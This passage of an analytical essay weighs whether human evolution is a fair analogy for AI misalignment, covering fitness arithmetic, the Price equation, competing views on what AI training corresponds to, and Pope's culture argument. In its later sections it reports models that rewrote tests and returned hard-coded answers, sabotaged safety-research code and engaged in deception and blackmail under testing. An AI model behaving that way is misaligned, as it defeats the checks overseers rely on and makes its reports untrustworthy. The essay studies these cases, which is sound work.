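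Men can also donate sperm informally. Another commenter put the cost of sending it to a recipient by courier at about $125, with roughly a 10 percent chance of pregnancy per cycle. That comes to about $1,250 per pregnancy, and recipients often cover the cost. Even the men who donate seldom seem to be motivated by genetic fitness. *Coping with rejection as a sperm donor* lists the main motives in earlier research as money, curiosity about sperm quality and altruism.

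Egg donation is a much weaker test, because it requires hormone treatment and a medical procedure and leads to far fewer children. One donation usually goes to one recipient, and Cryos allows a woman to donate up to six times. *An analysis of the outcome of 2,443 women* (Pacey, Lassen and colleagues, 2026) found that the bank's Florida clinic accepted 2.5 percent of the women who applied in the same two years. About half of the applicants failed entry criteria such as age and weight. A woman could therefore care a great deal about fitness and still have good reason not to apply.

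### The size of the human population

Cannell accepts that many individuals fall far short of the fitness they could achieve, but thinks this is the wrong measure. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* instead uses roughly the number of copies of human genes, with a typical great ape species as the baseline. Humans score more than 10,000 times that baseline. Cannell accuses Soares of criticising a detail of the design while ignoring how well it worked. A brain that consciously calculated its fitness would probably have done worse.

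In Cannell's view, childless people are not evidence of failure either. Natural selection acts on many variants at once and requires only that some reproduce more than others. In many species, only a small fraction of individuals reproduce.

Cannell also describes what failure would have looked like. If high intelligence tended to turn animals away from reproduction, some species should have become clever, lost interest in having young and died out. Archaeologists might have found the ruins of elephant cities, or traces of a dinosaur civilisation that suddenly ended. They have found nothing of the kind. But as a reader pointed out, this is also what one would expect if hardly any species ever became that intelligent. If humans are the only one, the record contains a single trial, which is still running. (A species that had died out in this way would also not be here to discuss it.)

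How successful humans appear also depends on the measure. Humans are far less numerous than the ocean bacterium *Pelagibacter communis*, which has a population of around 10²⁸, and cattle have a greater total biomass than humans. Cattle are so numerous because people breed them for food, so a species can flourish for reasons that have little to do with its members' goals. Humans, unlike cattle, brought about their own increase, but they may have done so mostly while trying to eat well and stay alive.

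### A gene that spreads while the population shrinks

TekhneMakre, a pseudonymous critic of Cannell's essay, replied that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to the alternatives in the same population, whether or not that population grows. TekhneMakre imagined a gene that slightly helps its carriers but makes every member of the species reproduce a little less for each copy in existence. Such a gene takes over even if it drives the species extinct, while a gene with the opposite effects disappears.

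Suppose that carriers of a new gene have 5 percent more offspring than non-carriers, but that the gene also reduces everyone's reproduction as it spreads, by 20 percent once everyone has it. Trees are a real example of this kind of trade-off. A bush that evolves a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water and nutrients, but when every plant has a trunk, they shade one another and have less energy left for fruit. If p is the share of the population that carries the gene, average numbers of offspring are

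carriers: 1.05 × (1 − 0.2p)

non-carriers: 1 × (1 − 0.2p)

Carriers are always 5 percent ahead, so the gene takes over in the same 188 generations as a harmless one with that advantage. Mean fitness is 1 at the start and about 0.92 when half the population carries the gene. When everyone does, it is

1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84

Each generation is now 16 percent smaller than the one before. At that rate, a population of a million would be gone in about 80 generations, unless having more room let the survivors raise more young.

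Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, explains how selection can keep improving organisms without making populations grow faster. The change in mean fitness has two parts. While a gene is rare, the environment is still the old one, and carriers do better than their ancestors did. In one example, their fitness rises from 1 to 1.05, a gain of 0.05. But the spread of the gene changes the environment, and fitness falls from 1.05 to 0.84, a loss of 0.21. Selection accounts for the gain, but it doesn't ensure that the loss is smaller.

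Kokko also describes a long-running laboratory experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*. The evolved bacteria generally outnumber their ancestors when the two share a flask. When grown in separate flasks, the evolved bacteria produce fewer but larger cells than their ancestors.

Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when adaptation drives a population extinct. According to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, it appears in many kinds of ecological model but has been little studied in real populations. The invented gene therefore shows what selection allows, but nobody knows how often such extinctions happen.

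Another reader of Cannell's essay objected to TekhneMakre's measure, relative frequency. A gene that cut a population from a million to ten, while spreading to all ten survivors, would get a perfect score, and if the species then died out, the gene's frequency would be undefined. Cannell thought the choice of measure made no difference, because humans do well on any reasonable one. He also pointed out that species and local groups compete, which tends to remove the most destructive genes. TekhneMakre did not deny this, but argued that nearly all the selection that built complex organs took place among genes in the same population. This seems right for brains, because individuals are born and die far more often than species form and go extinct, so selection among individuals has had many more chances to shape brains.

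### What the Price equation measures

In 1970 George Price, a former chemist who had taken up evolutionary theory in London, published an equation that separates selection from everything else that changes a population. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in a form equivalent to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is some trait of each parent, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. Each parent's fitness, w, is measured relative to the population average, so its mean is always one. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. Gardner defines selection as this term. The last term covers systematic differences between parents and their offspring, such as those caused by mutation.

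The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it can't predict what will evolve. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying his team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that this is exactly what a child learning football needs to know.

For the gene in the example, let z be 1 for carriers and 0 for everyone else, and suppose that offspring always inherit their parent's type, so that the last term is zero. When half the population carries the gene, carriers have 0.945 offspring on average and non-carriers 0.9. The mean is 0.9225, which makes their relative fitness 1.024 and 0.976. The covariance is

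0.5 × 1.024 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.012

and the share of carriers rises from 50 to 51.2 percent. Without the harm to the population, the two groups would have had 1.05 and 1 offspring, and their relative fitness would have been the same. The harm cancels out because it affects everyone equally. Once everybody has the gene, the covariance is zero, although the population is still shrinking by 16 percent per generation.

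The same cancellation applies to Cannell's evidence. If farming and medicine had let every person raise ten times as many children, nobody's relative fitness would have changed. Average relative fitness is one whether a population grows or shrinks, so neither the enormous human population nor a general fall in birth rates measures humanity's success by the standard of selection within the species. Relative fitness can show only that some people leave more descendants than others, or that a person could have left more than they did. TekhneMakre's complaint was of the second kind, because it was about opportunities people knowingly pass up.

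### Survival as the standard

In 2023 Katja Grace, who studies the likely effects of AI, proposed a much broader standard. Genes are only one kind of thing that can last or copy itself. Grace argues that natural selection favours whatever tends to exist, including ideas that people remember, tools that are easy to copy and rocks at the bottom of a mountain. Humans might well destroy themselves, but they also have some chance of spreading to other galaxies and lasting for an extremely long time. Grace found it striking that urges suited to life 200,000 years ago could lead to this, almost as if people had been aiming for it.

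One reader objected that this was group selection under another name. Biologists in the first half of the twentieth century often explained traits by the good of the species, but later gave this up. *The Meaning of Death*, a paper on parasites whose cells kill themselves, summarises the reason: competition between individuals usually destroys the benefits of cooperating, so selection adapts whole groups only in exceptional circumstances. Gardner shows that one can always split selection into a part between groups and a part within them, and that the mathematics does not determine in advance which is larger. Selection between groups is therefore possible, but Grace would need evidence that it shaped human motives. The objection has less force if existence is only a measure for judging how humans turned out, but then a good score would be little evidence that people pursue what selection favoured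 in their ancestors.

Another objection is that survival is useful for almost any goal. Painters, misers and missionaries all have reasons to stay alive and acquire resources, and a civilisation made up of any one of these groups might expand into space. An AI with goals its developers never intended would have the same reasons. Human survival is therefore weak evidence that humans inherited the right goal. Grace's argument gives more reason to expect that advanced AIs will be good at surviving than that they will do what people want.

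It is also unclear what should count as success in the distant future. A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* noted that the history of life so far fits several standards equally well. Selection might have been favouring copies of DNA molecules, or copies of anything that works like DNA, including accurate simulations. If people moved their minds to computers, they might score very highly on one standard and zero on the other, and nothing in the past determines which is correct. Soares accepts that natural selection is not the sort of thing that can want one or the other. He doesn't find this comforting, because an AI might decide that human wishes are also too incoherent to count as clear goals, and it might not care about them anyway.

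### Breeding moths for colour

Kaj Sotala questions the assumption, shared by Soares and Cannell, that natural selection selects for fitness. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* makes the case with an imaginary breeder who has 100 moths. Their colour depends on a gene with a light version and a dark version, and each moth has two copies of the gene. Thirty-six moths have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies, so 120 of the 200 copies, or 60 percent, are light.

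The breeder likes pale moths. All 36 moths with two light copies get to breed, along with 36 of the mixed ones and 8 of those with two dark copies. If each of them passes on 100 copies of the gene, the next generation gets

light: 36 × 100 + 36 × 50 = 5,400

dark: 36 × 50 + 8 × 100 = 2,600

and the light version's share rises to 67.5 percent. The fitness of each version is the number of copies passed on for every copy at the start. It is 5,400 / 120, or 45, for the light version and 2,600 / 80, or 32.5, for the dark one.

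The breeder wanted pale moths, and the two numbers measure how strongly that preference favoured the light version. It would be odd to say the breeder was trying to produce moths with high fitness. Sotala argues that the same is true in nature, where the equations are identical but birds do the choosing. Pale peppered moths used to be the norm in England because birds had trouble seeing them. Dark ones took over in cities blackened by soot, and pale ones returned when the air became cleaner.

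Sometimes selection even favors a trait, then its loss, then the trait again. Bacteria that make both a toxin and its antidote can kill their rivals. Once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, and bacteria that stop making it do better. With no toxin around, making the antidote wastes energy too. When most bacteria have lost the antidote, those that make both can kill their rivals again.

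Sotala concludes that selection favoured many different traits at different times, and that we should expect the resulting minds to want the particular things it favoured rather than fitness. Sotala thinks people still want those things.

A reader accepted the arithmetic but replied that cause and effect run differently in the two cases. The breeder starts with a preference for pale moths and arranges for them to leave more offspring. In the wild, a colour spreads because it helps moths survive in their surroundings. The breeder would go on choosing pale moths even if someone painted the breeding shed black, but if someone painted the tree trunks black, birds would start to miss the dark moths and selection would reverse. Survival and reproduction explain why selection favours pale moths in one place and dark moths in another, so it is reasonable to say that selection is for survival and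 reproduction.

Gardner's terms also support the reply. He calls a trait such as colour the "character under selection" and fitness the "target of selection", which is close to the opposite of Sotala's title. The difference is partly verbal, because Gardner uses "target" for whatever quantity drives selection through its covariance with the trait, and an evolved mind needn't want that quantity. Sotala is still right that selection could act only on the traits organisms had, and a desire for fitness was not one of them.

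### Where the dispute between Cannell and TekhneMakre ended

Cannell and TekhneMakre argued in the comments on Cannell's essay, then continued in a written dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre first clarified the terms. "Humans" can mean individual people or humanity as a whole. "Evolution" can mean the general tendency of things that copy themselves to become common, or the particular history of selection that produced humans. Cannell was comparing humanity with the general tendency, while TekhneMakre was comparing individuals with their own lineage's history.

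Cannell and TekhneMakre agreed that individuals vary a great deal in how much they pursue fitness. A few people do seem to pursue it, such as men who go to great lengths to father children by donating sperm, sometimes illegally. They disagreed about Elon Musk, whose many children Cannell saw as a sign that brains push people toward fitness without their knowing it. TekhneMakre replied that someone really trying to maximise fitness would be donating sperm.

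Cannell mainly argued that any misalignment must have had little effect. For about 10,000 years, human brains have been a major force in reshaping the world to suit human desires rather than fitness, yet the human population has grown enormously. Cannell reasoned that if those desires had been badly at odds with fitness, human fitness should have been low.

TekhneMakre answered that people develop technology for their own reasons, and that the resulting power also leads, for a while, to more copies of their DNA. To find out what people want, one has to look at what they do when they no longer need that power for something else. Many have sex but take care to avoid pregnancy, even though they could raise a child. TekhneMakre is repelled by the idea of a world populated only by copies of TekhneMakre, and hopes that life will eventually stop depending on DNA.

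Cannell called this circular, because it counts as evidence a failure that hasn't happened yet. TekhneMakre replied that what people already say and feel about their goals is part of the historical record. Both points have some force. Hopes about the distant future can't show that humans have done badly so far, but we also can't infer from their reproductive success to date what they will do with more power, especially now that world fertility has probably fallen below replacement.

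TekhneMakre was at first willing to say that humans are misaligned with evolution, but dropped this part of the argument during the dialogue. TekhneMakre came to think that the claim makes little sense because evolution has no utility function, which here means a ranking of possible futures that an agent uses to make plans. A computer program can find faster chip layouts without having preferences about what happens in the rest of the world. Natural selection similarly produces well-adapted organisms without planning ahead or preferring one distant future to another. Cannell disagreed, arguing that any process that consistently pushes things in one direction is an optimiser, and that the direction is its utility function.

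TekhneMakre then proposed two terms. An agent is "values-misaligned" with its maker if another agent made it and it goes on to override that agent's goals. Humans can't be values-misaligned with evolution, because evolution has no goals. An agent is "selection-misaligned" with the process that produced it if that process selected strongly for one thing and the agent pursues another. TekhneMakre holds that humans are selection-misaligned with evolution.

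The objections don't refute this narrower claim. It doesn't require natural selection to want anything, and it can be true of a species with eight billion members. It is also consistent with Sotala's argument, since Sotala agrees that people were never given fitness as a goal. The claim is modest, and a commenter on Cannell's essay observed that practically everyone accepts that a learning process can produce a system that doesn't want what the process rewarded, while hardly anyone thinks it must. The disagreement is about how often this happens and how badly such a system then does by the original standard. Humans have a mixed record by that standard, because the species has done extremely well so far while most individuals pass up easy ways to leave more descendants.

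Unlike natural selection, developers have goals for the future, so an AI could be misaligned with them in both of TekhneMakre's senses. Cannell expects AI to turn out about as well for its makers as humans did by the standard of fitness, but this depends on there being many AIs, so that the failures of some matter little overall. Cannell compares a single AI suddenly taking over the world to one medieval person gaining control of the world by magic, and puts the chance that such a world would still score reasonably well on fitness between 50 and 90 percent. Cannell considers this kind of takeover unlikely.

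## Which part of AI training corresponds to evolution

Cannell is optimistic because he compares natural selection with the AI industry as a whole. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with training a single system, and they expect disaster. Byrnes and Pope think training a system is more like one person's life, with evolution playing a smaller part or none. All of them could agree about what happened to human motives and still expect different things of AI.

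### Matching the parts

Yudkowsky and Soares compare natural selection to gradient descent because both blindly adjust a system's internals until its behaviour improves. In their analogy, a newly trained network corresponds to a human who already has evolved drives, and modern life corresponds to what happens once the network can invent new options for itself.

Byrnes argued in 2021, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, that AI training corresponds to the learning a brain does during its lifetime, not to evolution. His example is an AI that learns to play Pac-Man. One algorithm takes in the screen and chooses moves, and a learning algorithm edits it so that it plays better. Byrnes thinks the learning algorithm's real counterpart is the brain's own learning, even though evolution also edited the brain. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he matches the genome with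 the code that programmers write, and an adult with the finished Pac-Man player. In his view, evolution corresponds at most to an automatic search over a few settings, which programmers may not run.

Cannell also matches the genome with code, and in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* describes how engineers develop that code. They take ideas from earlier papers, combine them and keep what works, so designs vary and compete somewhat as genes do. The process is far quicker than biological evolution because ideas recombine much more freely than genes and people choose the combinations intelligently.

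| Human case | Training as evolution | Training as a lifetime | AI industry as evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | A small search over settings, or the programmers' own design work | Engineers trying, copying and combining designs |
| Genome | The network's numbers | Training code, including the reward | Training code |
| Innate drives | Motives that training leaves in the network | The reward that programmers write | The reward that programmers write |
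| Learning within a lifetime | What the system works out after training | The training run | The training run |
| An adult | The system in use | The trained system | One trained system among many |
| Values to expect in AI | Proxies that come apart from the target later | Values that depend on the reward and the training data | Good enough on average, with many individual failures |

### What each comparison predicts

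If training resembles evolution, a network should end up wanting various things that went along with high scores. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might like moving its arm in smooth patterns, getting approving looks or seeing bright colours. Any of these preferences would lead it to paint the barn, but a much more capable AI might satisfy them without painting a barn.

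If training resembles a lifetime, the better precedent is how people acquire values from their drives and their upbringing. Pope expects that the main effect of training a model to act in some way in one situation is to make it more likely to act similarly in similar situations. Pope also thinks that a model's values come mostly from its training data, and that technical choices, such as the variant of gradient descent, hardly affect how nice it is. Pope considers human learning a much better guide to AI than evolution, but still not a very good one.

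Upbringing works on a child who already has human social drives, and an AI may have nothing like them. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that empathy began because the easiest way for early humans to predict one another was to use their own brains as models of other people's. Early humans then felt some of what they imagined others feeling, which would explain why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on a toe. A network that learns about humans from text has no similar brain to reuse, so it could learn to predict pain without feeling any sympathy. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that raising an AI like a child would not make it a good citizen. Their account of empathy is speculative, but the conclusion requires only that human upbringing relies on something already in the child. In Byrnes's version of the comparison, programmers would have to write that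 part into the reward.

Cannell's prediction that AI will turn out well in aggregate depends on whether the systems fail in different ways. Suppose the error in an AI's goals has a part that differs randomly from one system to the next, with typical size s, and a part of size c that all the systems share. The typical error in the average goal of N systems is

√(c² + s²/N)

In an invented example with s = 3 and c = 1, the error is 3.2 for one system and 1.04 for a hundred, and adding more systems never brings it below 1. The shared part could be large, because copies of one model start with identical goals and rival companies use similar data and methods.

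TekhneMakre objected to a different part of Cannell's comparison, the standard by which the industry selects ideas. Engineers keep an idea if it makes an AI do something impressive, and they patch the faults they notice. If they could keep patching forever, the result might reflect what people really want. But the same process could produce a very powerful AI long before that happened, much as selection produced intelligent humans without a strong desire for descendants.

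### Whether ancient and modern humans are separate training runs

Pope argues that the human case doesn't show what happens when a system learns in one environment and then acts in another, because every human brain starts learning afresh. The brains of a forager in ancient Africa and an office worker in Tokyo come from two separate training runs, with much the same design but different data. We should expect the two people to behave differently, and the difference is weak evidence about how one trained system will behave when its surroundings change.

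People whose circumstances change during their lives provide a partial test of this objection. The American fertility rate fell from 3.65 in 1960, when the pill went on sale as a contraceptive, to about 1.7 in 1976. Nearly all the women who could have had a child in 1976 were born before the pill was available, and those over 30 had spent their childhoods without it. So many of the same people changed their behavior when their options and society changed, and the fall in fertility did not require a new generation that had grown up with modern contraception.

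Pope could reply that these women had never stopped learning. A brain receives rewards and corrects its predictions throughout life, so an adult in a new situation is still being trained there. This is a good reply about models whose weights stay fixed during use, but it is less reassuring about AI that keeps learning after deployment, because such a system would be in much the same position as the women.

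Innate drives are a cleaner test. Someone who first tastes saccharin at 40 finds it sweet immediately, before learning anything about it. In Byrnes's account of the brain, that response comes from innate circuits, which natural selection shaped long before artificial sweeteners existed. Pope's objection therefore works much better against comparisons based on learned values, such as how many children people want, than against those based on drives.

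But if training corresponds to a lifetime, a drive corresponds to the reward rather than to a learned value. A taste for sweetness that saccharin can satisfy would then resemble a reward that fails to capture what its designer intended, which is a failure of outer alignment. Natural selection can't illustrate that kind of failure because it had no intentions, so the lifetime comparison needs a designer with intentions.

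### The designer who comes back

That designer is Ev, an imaginary demigod who designs humans and returns after 100,000 years. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* compares her to the programmers who will build advanced AI, human learning to training, and adults to trained AIs that continue to learn. It compares the 100,000 years to a period in which AIs work things out and get things done without people understanding and approving every step.

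Ev wants each human to do about as well as possible at passing on genes, given what everyone else is doing. (Byrnes added the last condition after Sotala pointed out that fitness is relative, so its average across the species can't rise.) Her design passes its test in Africa, although none of the humans there knows what fitness is. The missing goal does little harm while people have the same options as their ancestors, but it matters much more once they can change their surroundings.

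In Byrnes's story, Ev has also designed wasps and trees, and she checks on each species after 5,000 generations. When one surprises her, it is usually because something outside it, such as the climate, has changed. Occasionally a species changes its own habitat, for example by digging holes that alter the soil. Humans have done this faster and more drastically than anything else she has made, and Byrnes is confident that another visit in 100,000 years would shock her even more.

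The story doesn't depend on gradient descent resembling natural selection, and it survives Pope's objection because it treats each life as a training run. It keeps the warning that someone can write sensible drives, test them, and fail to foresee what learners will want after they have transformed their world. Byrnes also allows that learners may alter the drives themselves, as people do when they take appetite suppressants. An AI that could edit its own reward would have a similar option.

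However, a surprise need not be bad. If people replaced their DNA with a substitute that never caused cancer, Ev might be delighted or horrified, depending on whether she cared about DNA itself. Byrnes leaves readers to choose her goal, so we can't use her reaction to estimate how likely AI is to disappoint its makers.

One could also object that Ev is not very smart, and that a careful designer would have predicted ice cream. Byrnes hopes programmers will do better but doubts that all of them will. He thinks the drives proposed by Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, would obviously make an AI seek power callously, and that LeCun keeps proposing them even though critics have pointed this out. He also suspects ice cream seems predictable mainly because we already know about it.

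### Choosing a target, testing and correcting

Developers choose what to train an AI for and can change it when they dislike the results. Natural selection did not choose fitness as a target, and it can't intervene when a child develops tastes that will lead to fewer descendants. Pope argues that to repeat evolution's failure, developers would have to build a learner whose own measure of success left out human values entirely, then let it run without supervision.

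*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI developers to breeders. Dogs show how much breeders can influence behaviour. People bred them to be friendly and follow instructions, and most dogs still behave this way in flats and cars, which their ancestors never saw. But breeding border collies to herd sheep gave them a broader drive, so a collie with no sheep may try to round up children or chase traffic.

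Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers choose a score, and that gradient descent makes whatever changes raise the score most easily, including changes that build in unwanted drives. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives flattery as an example. This is a good reason to doubt that choosing the right target is enough. The argument is less convincing when a developer can see the fault and train again, just as a breeder can stop breeding from dogs that chase cars. But someone has to notice the fault first, as with the coin in CoinRun.

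Developers can look for faults in a system before they release it. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, outside testers found that an early version engaged in more deception and sabotage than any other model they had examined. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, also from the book's online material, quotes Anthropic's account of the final version. Anthropic believed that this version behaved roughly like other models in such situations, but it based this on similar scenarios and had not repeated the original tests. Extreme actions such as blackmail had become rare and hard to provoke, but they were still more common than in earlier models. Human evolution had no comparable stage of testing and correction before release, though Anthropic's tests could lead to corrections only for the behaviour they revealed.

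Byrnes supports testing but doubts that it can justify high confidence in a system that keeps learning. He has seen a vast amount of human behaviour and can observe his own mind from the inside, yet he remains very uncertain what humanity will be like in future. An AI running a company would have to keep figuring things out in areas nobody could have tested in advance. The relevant human comparison is predicting how someone's goals will change over decades, which is much harder than predicting how they will answer one question.

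He thinks supervision during use is a more important difference, since Ev left humans alone for 100,000 years, while developers can check on their systems every day. Optimists such as Pope and Beren Millidge add that people can judge outcomes they don't know how to bring about. Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, for example, but he is firmly against making one. An AI could learn such preferences long before it gained the relevant abilities, and it could ask people when unsure.

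Byrnes answers that this works only if the AI still wants to obey after its ideas and options have changed many times. Continued training can also move values in the wrong direction. Pope, who is generally optimistic, thinks letting AIs keep refining their own training data is riskier than having them help design better software, because strange feedback loops could carry them away from human values. He still expects the risk to be manageable, partly because today's models learn from varied material without losing their alignment.

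### More room than a genome

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs from natural selection, but they argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that the differences make matters worse. Their main example is how much each process can store. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, contains 405 billion adjustable numbers. At two bytes each, they take up

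405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes

or more than 1,000 times as much as the genome.

They think the genome's limited space is partly why humans became capable of real friendship. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, but a genome couldn't hold a complete guide to when betrayal would go unnoticed. Genes that made people care about their friends were a simpler way to get much the same result. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of separate patterns for sounding friendly, so caring is less necessary to produce friendly behavior.

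This argument is plausible, but a small genome doesn't guarantee kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that male lions kill cubs fathered by other males. They also accept that gradient descent has some preference for simple solutions. The extra room also removes one obstacle that kept fitness out of human motives. DNA can't refer to a concept that a brain will form only after birth, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network, including those that represent concepts. If a model has a concept of honesty, training can connect that concept directly to what the model writes.

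### Models that already know what people mean

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith builds on the same difference in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, his review of the book. Language models first learn to predict huge amounts of human writing, which gives them some version of concepts such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty before developers do most of the work of shaping their behaviour. Natural selection, by contrast, could not make humans want fitness directly, because none of their ancestors had a concept of it.

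Carlsmith concludes only that human concepts are more likely to shape an AI's motives if the AI learns them early. He accepts that an AI could understand honesty perfectly without caring about it. Biology students understand fitness without wanting to maximise it, but they learn about it years after they acquire their drives. A language model, roughly speaking, acquires its concepts before its motives, and there is no example of that order in human evolution.

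In the book's online material, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that human data makes success astronomically more likely, but they think the chance remains extremely small. They note that a model can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk, and what friends say without becoming anyone's friend. They also point out that ChatGPT has encouraged the delusions of users in psychosis, although it readily explains, when asked, that this is harmful. They allow that it may lose track of this knowledge after hours of conversation. Either way, the example shows that knowing what people want isn't enough to produce good behaviour. But it doesn't show that the knowledge makes little difference, and one kind of failure is far from enough to support the claim that the chance remains extremely small.

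Carlsmith suspects that the motives of current models would look very strange if we understood them. He is less alarmed by this than Yudkowsky and Soares because he thinks an AI's motives need not be exactly right. An image classifier can recognise cats reliably enough for everyday use, even though it misclassifies certain altered pictures that would never fool a person. Similarly, an AI with odd motives might follow instructions and refuse chances to seize power. That is a much lower standard than having goals people would be happy for it to pursue without limit. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to depend on strange motives in an AI smarter than people, and he would want to move on from that situation quickly.

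### What reviewers made of the analogy

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson takes the central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to be that we can't predict what today's AIs will want when they are far more powerful, just as nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like ice cream or that peacocks would like enormous tails. In this form, the argument might apply to almost any mind that changes a great deal, as Hanson's title suggests. Not knowing what an AI will want also isn't enough reason to expect it to want something terrible, so Yudkowsky and Soares argue further that very few possible goals would leave room for people.

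Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, objects in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the analogy with evolution without setting out their premises clearly or offering a theory that data could refute. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues that the data already count against their view, because developers have applied more and more reinforcement learning and the resulting models seem nice and somewhat naive, like "the world's smartest 12-year-old".

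The philosopher William MacAskill also reviewed the book. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says its arguments were worse than he had expected. He regards the danger as serious and puts the chance of an AI takeover somewhere between 1 and 40 percent, with his own estimate toward the lower end. But he sees no support for being confident that present work on alignment could not make a meaningful difference, even with help from AI and extra time.

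MacAskill's criticism is hard to answer with evidence from human evolution, which can at most suggest how training might go wrong. The good behaviour of current models is weaker evidence than it seems, because an AI with a proxy goal would also behave well in ordinary conditions. But if people counted every failure in a theory's favour and no success against it, the theory would deserve Mechanize's complaint. Carlsmith similarly argues, about AI safety debates in general, that anyone who learns from models behaving badly in unfamiliar situations should also learn from them behaving well.

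### Models that learned to cheat

Researchers can test parts of the dispute by training a model on a reward with a known flaw and then observing how it behaves in other settings.

Coding is a natural example, because developers often reward a model when its program passes a set of tests, which is only a proxy for the program working properly. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, occasionally wrote programs that just returned the answers the tests expected, and sometimes changed the tests. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites a user who caught the model doing this repeatedly. It apologised each time, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. The model seems to have kept optimizing for the proxy after training, although writing code for a customer is not very different from writing code in training.

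In November 2025 Anthropic researchers published a more revealing experiment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, such as making a program exit before a test could fail. Then they trained it on real coding tasks where these tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own.

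The experiment observed the same model in the situations that shaped it and then in new ones, so Pope's objection about separate training runs does not apply. It supports Yudkowsky and Soares's warning that a flawed reward can produce bad behaviour far from the original task. But the model carried over something broader than a proxy. An urge to pass tests, like a squirrel's urge to bury nuts, would not explain why it sabotaged safety research.

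The researchers also told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still cheated, but most of the bad behaviour elsewhere disappeared. The model seems to have learned different lessons depending on what the cheating meant. This is easier to understand if training resembles a lifetime, since a child who bluffs in a card game learns a different lesson from one who gets away with lying to a teacher. It also fits Carlsmith's view that human concepts shape what models become, though here a concept of wrongdoing apparently helped bad behaviour spread. The 12 percent figure doesn't show how often ordinary training goes wrong in this way, because the researchers chose tasks they knew were vulnerable and told the model how to exploit them.

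## Whether AI development can repeat the jump that culture gave humans

The cheating experiment shows how a model can behave in situations unlike its training, but not how quickly such situations will arise. Humans encountered them very quickly by the standards of natural selection, because culture transformed human life while brains stayed much the same. Soares expects a similar leap in AI. Pope replied in 2023 that the human leap had a specific cause with no counterpart in AI training.

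### Pope's arithmetic

Pope starts from how much animals learn and then lose. Suppose a brain adjusts itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years. There are about 31.5 million seconds in a year, so one brain makes

2 × 31.5 million × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

updates per generation (Pope rounds this to 1.2 billion). In the same time, natural selection makes one. In most species, Pope argues, all of this learning disappears when the animal dies. Humans pass some of it on. If only one update in 10,000 survives in the shared culture, that still leaves

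1.26 billion / 10,000 = 126,000

updates per generation, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes. On this account, human brains did not suddenly become much better at learning. They had been learning an enormous amount all along, and the jump came when people found a way to keep a little of it.

AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. To do so, they would have to train millions of small models, delete them all, make one slight change to the design and start again. Instead, they put most of their computing power into one large model. Pope doubted that all of OpenAI's preliminary tuning for GPT-4 used even as much computing power as the final training run.

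Developers do usually train each new model from scratch, which is wasteful in a way. But each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the last. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used

1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9

as much as the newest one, so recovering everything spent on them would add only 11 percent. Even if the factor is three, it would add only 50 percent. (Both factors are invented.) Pope concludes that AI training contains no hidden reserve like the one that culture released.

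### Whether the updates can be counted together

The weakest step in the calculation is counting one brain update and one generation of natural selection as the same unit. A brain update may record only where someone left a shoe, while a generation of selection tests every member of a population and can shift many gene variants at once. Pope thinks a single brain update probably accumulates information better than a generation of selection, but gives no measurement. The figure of one in 10,000 is also a guess, and the final ratio is directly proportional to it.

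Perreault compared artefacts with animal bodies and found that artefacts changed about six times as fast over 1,000 years. The size of a spear point is a poor measure of knowledge, but the gap between six and 100,000 shows how much the estimate depends on what is measured.

Pope's method also overestimates how fast chimpanzee culture should develop. If chimpanzees pass on only one update in ten million, and their brains update as often as ours, they still pass on 126 updates per generation. Their culture should then have been outpacing their genes by a factor of about 100, but traditions such as nut-cracking have developed far more slowly than that. Either most updates help the next generation very little, or knowledge builds up only when some condition besides the amount that survives is also met.

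The arithmetic therefore helps to explain why cultural change was fast once knowledge was accumulating, but not why the accumulation began.

### Kulveit's reply

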